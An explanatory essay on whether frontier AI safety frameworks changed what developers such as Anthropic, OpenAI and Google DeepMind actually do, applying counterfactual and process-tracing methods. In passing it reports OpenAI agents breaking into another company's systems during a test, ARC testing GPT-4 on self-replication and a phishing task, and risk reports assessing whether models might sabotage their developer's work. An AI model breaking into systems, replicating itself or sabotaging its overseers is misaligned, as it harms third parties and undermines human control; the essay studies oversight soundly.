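# Have safety frameworks changed what AI developers do? Estimating their counterfactual effect

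## What is a frontier safety framework, and what does it ask of a developer?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what protections it will put in place if it finds those abilities. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises and are still mostly voluntary, although California, New York and the European Union have started to require large developers to publish something similar.

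Frontier safety frameworks address rare but very large dangers. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. It comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The threats that recur most are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, one that helps carry out cyberattacks, and one that speeds up AI research itself. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds (described levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards) in only nine, and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. The three without thresholds are from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

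### One model's path through a framework

Where thresholds exist, they work as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain ability, the developer applies certain safeguards before going further. Suppose Anthropic has a new model nearly ready in the spring of 2025. The relevant threshold is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. It covers any model able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

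Anthropic tests the model first. The tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, included trials of how much the model helped novices, a check on whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory biology. Testers have to work hard to draw out the model's abilities, because a carelessly prompted model looks safer than it is. Since October 2024, they have had to match the effort the company would expect from a real adversary, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

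The developer then compares the test results with the threshold. Under the same 2024 revision, Anthropic's staff must make a positive case that the model is still well short of the threshold, rather than wait for proof that it is dangerous. This requirement became important when the tests stopped giving clear answers. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests are too weak to show that it is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. In cases like this, Anthropic has applied the safeguards as a precaution. Other developers have done the same. The second *International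 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

The safeguards tied to this threshold are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Vetted users, such as legitimate biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. For security, it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, more tightly, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

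Under a frontier safety framework, a developer must hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force in May 2025, describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That month, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3, a stronger set of measures, to some models.

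Last, the company writes down what it decided and why. Under the 2025 rules, staff present the evidence about the threshold in a Capability Report and about the protections in a Safeguards Report. Outsiders mostly see the system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a Risk Report every three to six months, each covering all its released models and some internal ones. These reports are long. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the case that the company's models will not sabotage its work rests on eight numbered claims, each with its own section.

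Other companies define the biological threshold slightly differently. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much the model adds to expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI also has two tiers. It requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High", and during development as well for models that reach "Critical". OpenAI had placed no model in the Critical tier until September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that tier for cybersecurity.

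### Who decides, who can check, and who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member who runs the policy) make the final decision on a risk assessment and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose some of the directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of threats that the thresholds are based on.

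The people who judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are also responsible for a business that wants to sell it. They face limited checks. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgments were sound.

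The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. Without such a request, a full external review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on November 10, 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the system card for its newest released model had placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Unless the trust asks for a review, the requirement depends on a model crossing the threshold, so it is not obvious that the filing triggers it.

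Anthropic has already given outside reviewers access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside check is most useful for this kind of disagreement, over whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. From a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that rivals could use it, so readers cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusions. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the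 added transparency of the new reports in general but noted that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Outsiders may get closer access. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's.

The company can also rewrite the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and a log of the changes by the day the text takes effect. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", as OpenAI (2023) called its first framework.

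Some revisions change a framework's central promise. OpenAI originally promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company dropped this rule in April 2025 and that safety experts were divided over the new text, with some praising its clearer risk categories. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the same update allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise.

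### From METR's proposal to the versions in force

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to act on it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public, dated list of its framework's versions, and so does Google DeepMind in *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | METR introduces the concept |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy |
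| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, marked "beta" |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit |
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
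| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |

Sixteen companies originally signed the Seoul commitments, pledging to publish a framework of this kind, which had previously been the practice of three companies. Four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Most of the activity came in 2025, when twelve companies published or updated a framework, according to Bengio and colleagues.

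As of December 2026, the latest texts from the three pioneers are Anthropic's version 3.4, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and OpenAI's version 2. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a replacement, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test and Astra neared the Critical threshold. Anthropic's version 3 is a comprehensive rewrite that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI now handle their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is the foundation for its legal document and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

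### What the authors hoped for

In February 2026 Anthropic described what it had hoped its first policy would achieve. One hope was that the policy would be a forcing function, a public target that makes staff finish work they would otherwise postpone. If a model cannot launch without certain safeguards, staff have to build them first. In the current text, Anthropic explains that this pressure might be necessary because the work needs several parts of the company to cooperate, sometimes at a sacrifice, and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

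Anthropic also wanted to set an example for its rivals, in what it calls a race to the top. Amodei writes that when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic hoped that voluntary policies would become a template for law. It also expected thresholds to produce a shared view of risk, since a company that announced it had reached one could use the evidence to press governments and competitors to act too.

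By its own account, the first three went fairly well, but the last mostly failed because the test results were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders.

All of these are claims about cause and effect. Calling a policy a forcing function means that the work would have come later, or not at all, without it. Testing that claim requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what the developer would have done if the framework had not existed and all else had been the same. The published record does not settle this. For example, Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and a supporter of frameworks can point out that the policy came in 2023, the classifiers followed, and Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025. A critic can accept those dates and still argue that a company worried enough about biological weapons to write the policy would have built the classifiers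 anyway once its models became good at biology.

It is also unclear whether one developer's framework leads rivals to adopt their own. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic and may have been following its competitor, but it may instead have taken up the idea from METR, which had introduced the concept before either company published.

If frameworks change what developers do, then each loosened clause reduces safety somewhat, and a law requiring frameworks could extend their benefit to companies that would never have adopted one voluntarily. The revisions matter much less if developers would have behaved the same way anyway, and laws that copy the frameworks would then mostly improve documentation.

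## What would it mean for a framework to have changed a decision, and how could one tell?

A framework changed a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it. Statisticians call the results with and without the framework potential outcomes and write them as Y(1) and Y(0), where Y is the practice being measured. The framework's effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). For example, let Y be 1 if a developer releases a model with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and 0 if it releases the model without them. If a developer with a framework used the classifiers, the effect is 1 − 1 = 0 if it would have used them anyway, and 1 − 0 = 1 if it would have left them out.

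We can observe Y(1) for a developer with a framework and Y(0) for a developer without one, but never both for the same developer at the same time. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, but he did not conclude that causal knowledge is impossible. Someone who flicks a light switch can be fairly sure what the room would have looked like otherwise, but only by assuming that the light was not already flickering on its own. Estimating Y(0) for an AI developer that has a framework also requires an assumption like this, usually a much less secure one.

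Compliance compares what the developer did with the text of its policy, and an auditor can check it from documents. Additionality is the part of a practice that would not have happened, or not so soon or so fully, without the framework, so measuring it requires an estimate of Y(0). A company that promises to run tests it already runs complies fully without changing what it does. Another company might promise a safeguard by June and deliver it in September, when it would otherwise have delivered it the following March. That company has broken its promise, but the promise has still brought six months of extra protection. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures measures compliance, so even a review that found no violations would provide little evidence about additionality.

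A yes-or-no outcome is often too crude, because a framework may change only when a safeguard arrives or how strong it is. If only the timing changes, a researcher who compares outcomes with and without the framework a year later will find the safeguard in both cases and wrongly record no effect. As an example of a change in strength, Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) better, in the areas the classifiers cover, than they would have without something very like the policy.

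The comparison should also include the framework's downsides, such as the engineers' time it takes up, the legitimate users whom the classifiers block, and the other protections that nobody built as a result. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its model weights led it to neglect more routine security. If so, the framework improved protection against weight theft but weakened routine security.

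Some effects of a framework may be harmful. GovAI noted that Anthropic's older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky reports feeling that pressure, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. If Y measures how candid a company's risk assessments are, Y(1) − Y(0) could be negative.

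### Why the gap between companies is not the effect

Nobody can observe Y(0) for a company that has a framework, and using a company without one as a substitute can mislead. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on randomised experiments, illustrates the problem with American survey data from 2005, in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. The hospital group probably reported worse health because ill people are more likely to go to hospital, rather than because hospitals made them ill.

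The chapter splits any such gap into two parts. With D = 1 for those who received the treatment (here, developers that adopted a framework), D = 0 for the rest, and E for an average:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0])

The observed gap equals the effect on adopters plus the baseline difference, which is how much the two groups would have differed if neither had adopted a framework. Economists call this baseline difference selection bias. The equation is true by definition, whatever the numbers are.

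Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers find a safety practice at 80% of adopters and 30% of other developers, a gap of 50 percentage points. If 65% of the adopters would have had the practice anyway, the effect on adopters is 80 − 65 = 15 points, and the other 35 points (65 − 30) are baseline difference. This estimate depends on the 65% figure, which nobody observes. If the true figure were 40%, the effect would be 40 points. Without any information about that figure, one could say only that the effect lies between −20 and 80 points.

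Selection can make frameworks look more effective than they are, but it can also hide a real benefit. For AI developers the natural suspicion is the first, because companies that already worry about catastrophe are the ones that write policies about it. Scholars of treaties make a similar point about states that sign what they already intend to do. Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* shows how a benefit can be hidden, using an invented example of ten cancer patients for whom we know how long each would live after either surgery or chemotherapy. A perfect doctor gives every patient the better treatment. The surgery patients live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so surgery looks slightly harmful. In fact it gave the surgery patients 4.4 extra years, because they would have lived only 2.6 years with chemotherapy. The comparison hides this benefit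 because, if both groups had received chemotherapy, the surgery patients would have lived 4.8 years less than the others. Something similar could happen with frameworks if companies with weak safety practices adopted them under pressure to improve.

The same example shows why an effect on adopters need not hold for non-adopters. Surgery would have shortened the chemotherapy patients' lives by 3.2 years on average. A legislator who wants to impose frameworks on reluctant companies needs to know the effect on those companies, which the decomposition does not provide. In the illustrative case, the reluctant companies have more room to improve, since 70% of them lack the practice, but they may also be the most likely to write a framework without substance.

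If developers had been randomly assigned to write frameworks or not, the two groups would have had the same baseline on average, and the gap between them would estimate the frameworks' effect. No one ran such an experiment, so the effect has to be estimated in another way. Researchers often compare changes instead of levels (difference-in-differences), but this removes only the baseline differences that stay constant over time.

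### Direct effects, indirect effects and the missing world

A framework has a direct effect when one of its rules makes a developer act differently than it otherwise would. For example, managers might want to launch on Monday but have to delay because the classifiers aren't ready and the policy forbids launching without them. Such episodes should leave evidence, because someone has to cancel a plan.

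Indirect effects are harder to spot and may well be larger. Many of them come from changes in what staff prioritize. In Karnofsky's account, most of the old policy's influence inside Anthropic came from a shared understanding that leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met friction. No rule stopped staff who wanted to alter the classifiers or exempt a customer from them, but they were often told that the company would have to explain the change in the next update to its safeguards report.

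A framework can also have indirect effects outside the company that adopts it. Competitors may copy a safeguard, with or without the policy behind it, and legislators may copy the policy. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay in favour of these policies, predicted that they would make effective regulation easier, partly by providing information about what companies already do. By 2026, Karnofsky thought that requiring companies to have some such policy was a substantial part of the most promising legislation, but that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

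These wider effects make the comparison between companies unreliable. The usual method assumes that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. The lecture notes *Potential outcomes and causal estimands* build this assumption into their definition of the observed outcome. The short online guide *Potential Outcomes Framework in a Nutshell* gives the example of a job-training programme whose graduates teach their skills to people who never enrolled. Those people then earn more too, so comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect. Similarly, if a developer without a framework copies its rival's classifiers, its conduct no longer shows what the industry would look like without frameworks.

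It is also unclear what "no framework" means. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and here "no framework" could describe at least two situations. In the first, this company has no framework, but METR has still proposed the idea, competitors have still published theirs, and governments have still asked for them in Seoul. In the second, no company has a framework. The standard definition of a counterfactual holds everything else the same, so it implies the first.

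The answers can differ a good deal. With the invented figures, if no developer had a framework, the practice might appear at 55% of the present adopters (not 65%) and 20% of the others (not 30%), because nobody would have had an example to copy.

| Illustrative question | Adopters | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the practice now | 80% | 30% |
| Share if each adopter alone lacked its framework | 65% | not applicable |
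| Share if no developer had a framework | 55% | 20% |
| Effect of the developer's own framework | 15 points | not applicable |
| Effect of all frameworks together | 25 points | 10 points |

A board deciding whether to keep its own policy needs the 15-point figure, while a government judging the whole experiment needs the 25 and the 10. The raw gap of 50 points is not the right figure for either purpose.

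Without a published framework, a company might also have adopted a private rule with much the same effect. Karnofsky's claim about jailbreaks allows for this, because he credits something very like the policy, which leaves open how much depended on the particular text or on its being public.

### Too few companies, changing too fast

Holland describes several ways around the missing outcome, but none fits the AI industry well. One is to observe the same unit before and after treatment. This works when the unit would have stayed the same without the treatment and the earlier condition has no lasting effect, as with the light switch. AI developers don't meet the first requirement, because their models become more dangerous from one release to the next, which gives them a reason to add safeguards even without a written policy.

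A scientist can also compare two units that are alike in every relevant way, which careful preparation can make plausible in a laboratory. Developers differ in their products, owners and founders' beliefs. Those beliefs plausibly influence both the policy and the safeguards, which would make them a confounder, a factor that makes the two correlated even if neither causes the other.

The statistical solution is to estimate an average effect over a large population instead of the effect on each unit, ideally with treatment assigned at random. Here one would compare METR's twelve companies with frameworks against the eight or more Seoul signatories without them. With groups that small and the illustrative rates of 80% and 30%, the conventional 95% margin of error on the gap would be roughly 39 points either way. The 15-point effect is smaller than that margin and amounts to fewer than two of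 the twelve companies. More companies would narrow the margin but would not remove the 35-point baseline difference.

Frameworks also differ too much to count as a single treatment. Three of the twelve that METR covers contain no capability thresholds, so averaging over all of them mixes policies that could stop a release with policies that could not. Holland also warns that if effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit we care about. Even an accurate average across developers might therefore not show whether Anthropic would have built its classifiers without a policy.

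### Tracing a single decision

Process tracing is the main alternative. A researcher takes one decision, lists the rival explanations for it, and looks for evidence on which their predictions differ. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four tests that originated with the political scientist Van Evera. The tests differ in whether failing rules out a hypothesis and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The examples in the last column are invented.

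| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails | Example: did the framework cause the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker | A spokesperson credits the framework |
| Hoop | Survives, unconfirmed | Eliminated | The company had not already built the safeguard before anyone proposed the framework |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | Minutes show managers approving a launch without the safeguard, then postponing it because of the framework |
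| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A full record shows managers rejecting every other argument for the safeguard and yielding only to the framework |

Collier illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog stayed silent while someone took a racehorse from its stable. The silence suggests that the dog knew the intruder, but Collier classes this clue as only a straw in the wind. Several such clues together can be important evidence. Most of the evidence outsiders have about AI developers is of this kind, because the companies keep private the minutes and launch plans that could serve as a smoking gun.

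Collier warns against taking the four categories too rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop them altogether, because evidence supports a hypothesis more or less strongly and does not come in types. They use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival is true)

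The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The method suits a unique event because it doesn't require a population of similar companies. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that a particular source made a particular statement. The researcher then asks how likely the source would be to make that statement in each world, given what the source knows and stands to gain.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the framework led to a safeguard, and then an employee says it did. If that were true, the employee would probably say so, with a probability of, say, 0.9. But companies like to see their policies praised, so the employee might well say the same even if the framework had done nothing, with a probability of, say, 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, so the reader's probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

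The 0.6 for the rival depends on which explanations the rival includes. Fairfield and Charman want researchers to name concrete rivals, because "the framework did not matter" covers many different possibilities. Suppose there are two, equally likely, and in both the company would have built the safeguard anyway. If its staff credit the policy for the sake of publicity, the testimony has a probability of 0.9. If they are candid, it has a probability of 0.3. These average to 0.6, so the reader's probability that the framework mattered still ends at 0.6. But the probability of the publicity explanation also rises, from 0.25 to 0.3, while that of the candid one falls from 0.25 to 0.1. Staff praise therefore cannot distinguish a framework that changed the decision from one that was only good publicity.

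An admission against interest is stronger evidence. Suppose the employee says that managers had decided to release the model without the safeguard and gave way only because the policy forbade it. This embarrasses the company, which would have little reason to spread the story if it had meant to build the safeguard all along. Such statements are rare either way, so suppose the probability of hearing one is 0.2 if the framework mattered and 0.05 if it did not. The ratio is now 4, which raises the probability that the framework mattered from 0.5 to 0.8. Combined with the earlier testimony, and assuming that neither statement makes the other more likely, the admission brings the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86. If a known champion of frameworks conceded that the policy changed nothing, that could lower the probability just as sharply.

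Neither the employee's praise nor the admission is decisive evidence. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio) and suggest that decisive evidence needs about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The praise comes to less than 2 decibels and the admission to about 6.

Statements are seldom purely for or against the speaker's interest. Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch the idea of these policies in 2023 and later worked full-time on Anthropic's policy, so when he credits it with improving jailbreak resistance, this is closer to an employee's praise than to an admission against interest. He also writes that he does not believe any frontier company will pause or significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy. This concession seems to go against his interest as one of the idea's originators,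 but it also supported his argument at the time for removing the implied promise to pause, so it deserves less weight than it might first seem.

Repeated accounts add little evidence when they share a source. Five employees who independently gave the same account, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together move even odds to about 7.6 to 1. If all five were repeating the company's blog post, the odds would stay near 1.5 to 1. Fairfield and Charman therefore ask how surprising each new piece of evidence is given the earlier pieces, though they concede that this can be extremely hard to judge.

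They also acknowledge that the numbers are quite arbitrary. Other political scientists have doubted whether the method is practical or worth the effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* responds with a more favourable view. The hypotheses should also exclude one another, which is a particular difficulty here because "the framework mattered" and "the company's own convictions mattered" can both be true. It is better to compare specific claims, for example that without the framework the safeguard would have arrived at the same time, up to a year later, or not at all.

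Readers can use their own starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.2 moves to about 0.27 after the employee's praise alone, or to 0.5 after the admission alone. Someone who starts at 0.8 moves to about 0.86 or 0.94. If they still disagree, they can see whether they started with different views of the company's character or differ on how readily its staff would praise a policy that had done nothing.

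## What did developers do before the first frameworks, and what changed afterwards?

AI developers were already delaying releases and testing models for dangerous abilities before METR proposed frameworks in 2023. A framework cannot have caused a practice its developer already had, so frameworks deserve credit only for what they added. Most of the early evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which they wrote partly to defend their choices, though outsiders can check the release dates.

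### Holding models back, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. During the delay, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. It also arranged for four research organisations to study questions such as how easily disinformation generated by the models fools readers and how terrorists might use the models.

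OpenAI released the full model partly because the people it found discussing misuse showed little technical understanding and no sign of carrying it out. It also argued that secrecy no longer offered protection, because motivated people could replicate the model from public information. OpenAI weighed these considerations as it went along, without published thresholds.

Other groups showed similar caution without a framework. The team behind GROVER, a comparable model, also released it in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. A student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers, but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Such caution could also fail by accident. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service,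 but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Outsiders can confirm the late release but have to take Anthropic's word for the motive.

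The same document, from March 2023, contains stronger evidence of selection. Anthropic wrote that it would soon make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and that it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy came six months later, in September 2023. A sceptic can take the statement as proof that Anthropic was already inclined to behave this way. A supporter can reply that the framework was already in preparation and might have influenced staff before publication. On either view, September 2023 does not clearly separate Anthropic's behaviour without a framework from its behaviour under one.

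### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launch, and consulted more than 50 outside experts. Some of them tested whether the model could help people make nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 cut the research time by several hours with no loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers contained more errors. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

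The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. But ARC could not train the model further for the task and had no access to the version that OpenAI released, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to do that training and test the released version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

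OpenAI then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and reported that the model complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI also used classifiers and human reviewers to find misuse, and could warn, suspend or ban the users responsible.

OpenAI said it took the six months partly because it worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that delaying another six months would help reduce this risk, but OpenAI launched without the extra delay. No law or published policy dictated the choice. As the Federation of American Scientists observed in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, leading developers were then mostly free to decide for themselves when a model was safe enough to release.

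OpenAI had an internal check that resembled a framework. In an October statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. Neither company could deploy a model above a certain capability threshold without the board's approval, and GPT-4 was the first model above it. As OpenAI described it, the board ruled on deployment but not on training. Crossing the threshold triggered a review, and OpenAI mentioned no fixed set of safeguards. OpenAI pointed out the similarity to responsible scaling policies, and it had a motive to do so, since Anthropic had published one a month earlier and OpenAI's own was still in draft. Even so, the board's review of GPT-4 shows that OpenAI was using a capability threshold before any developer had published a framework. OpenAI also planned to use the lessons of that review in designing its Preparedness Framework,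 so an existing practice helped to shape the framework.

DeepMind relied more on ethical review. The Next Web (2023) described an internal committee of researchers, ethicists, safety and security staff and policy specialists that met regularly and could send projects for outside consultation. DeepMind's written Operating Principles also specified work it would not pursue. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, credit those principles with shaping how DeepMind shared AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. At a conference covered in IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022* (2022), DeepMind's chief business officer said that outside experts had also reviewed AlphaFold. DeepMind was therefore using outside review for a model with biological uses well before it published its first framework in May 2024.

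### The White House commitments of July 2023

Two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, several leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others on the market at the time.

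The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team these models (attack them to find flaws), with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. They also promised to restrict access to unreleased model weights, watch for insider threats, and publish a report on each significant new model, including its dangerous-capability tests where publishing them was responsible. The other five commitments covered sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

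The eight commitments already contained much of what frameworks later included about testing and reporting. The main thing missing was a requirement to act on the results. A company that tested its model and found it could help someone build a biological weapon would have kept its red-teaming promise, and none of the commitments would have required it to delay the release or add a safeguard.

The voluntary commitments seem to have had some influence of their own. In October 2023 OpenAI reported that it had tested DALL-E 3, an image generator, for visual information that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and described this work as within the scope of those commitments. It published its Preparedness Framework two months later. A researcher who compared only OpenAI's practices in early 2023 and in 2024 could easily credit the framework with this added testing.

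### The practices compared

| Practice | Before September 2023 | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Experts test GPT-4 for help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | Several developers compare test results with published thresholds | Present before, expanded after |
| Outside testing | ARC tests GPT-4 and Claude; more than 50 experts assess GPT-4 | More than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o; METR also reviews risk reports | Present before, expanded after |
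| System cards | OpenAI publishes cards for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 | Cards for more models; Anthropic adds Risk Reports | Present before, expanded after |
| Misuse filters | OpenAI's classifiers detect violations of its usage rules | Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers block dangerous biological and chemical material | Present before, expanded after |
| Protection of model weights | Developers pledge restricted access and insider-threat programmes | Anthropic applies the ASL-3 security standard | Present before, expanded after |
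| Named responsible officers | Committees at DeepMind and at OpenAI with Microsoft | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | New after, though committees existed before |
| Published thresholds tied to safeguards | Anthropic announces a plan to make such commitments | Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared have thresholds | New after |

The first five practices predate the frameworks, so the frameworks did not originate them. Frameworks may have made those practices more regular or more demanding, but it is hard to tell by how much from the raw comparison. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers in 2024, about twice as many as for GPT-4, and evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework. But GPT-4o could hold spoken conversations, and the testers spoke 45 languages between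 them, so some of the increase probably came from the new product.

Filters and monitoring kept developing too. OpenAI later reported using dedicated moderation models and disclosing misuse by state actors jointly with Microsoft. This built on monitoring it already had when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers are a better candidate for a framework effect, because the company's policy called for stronger deployment safeguards in advance.

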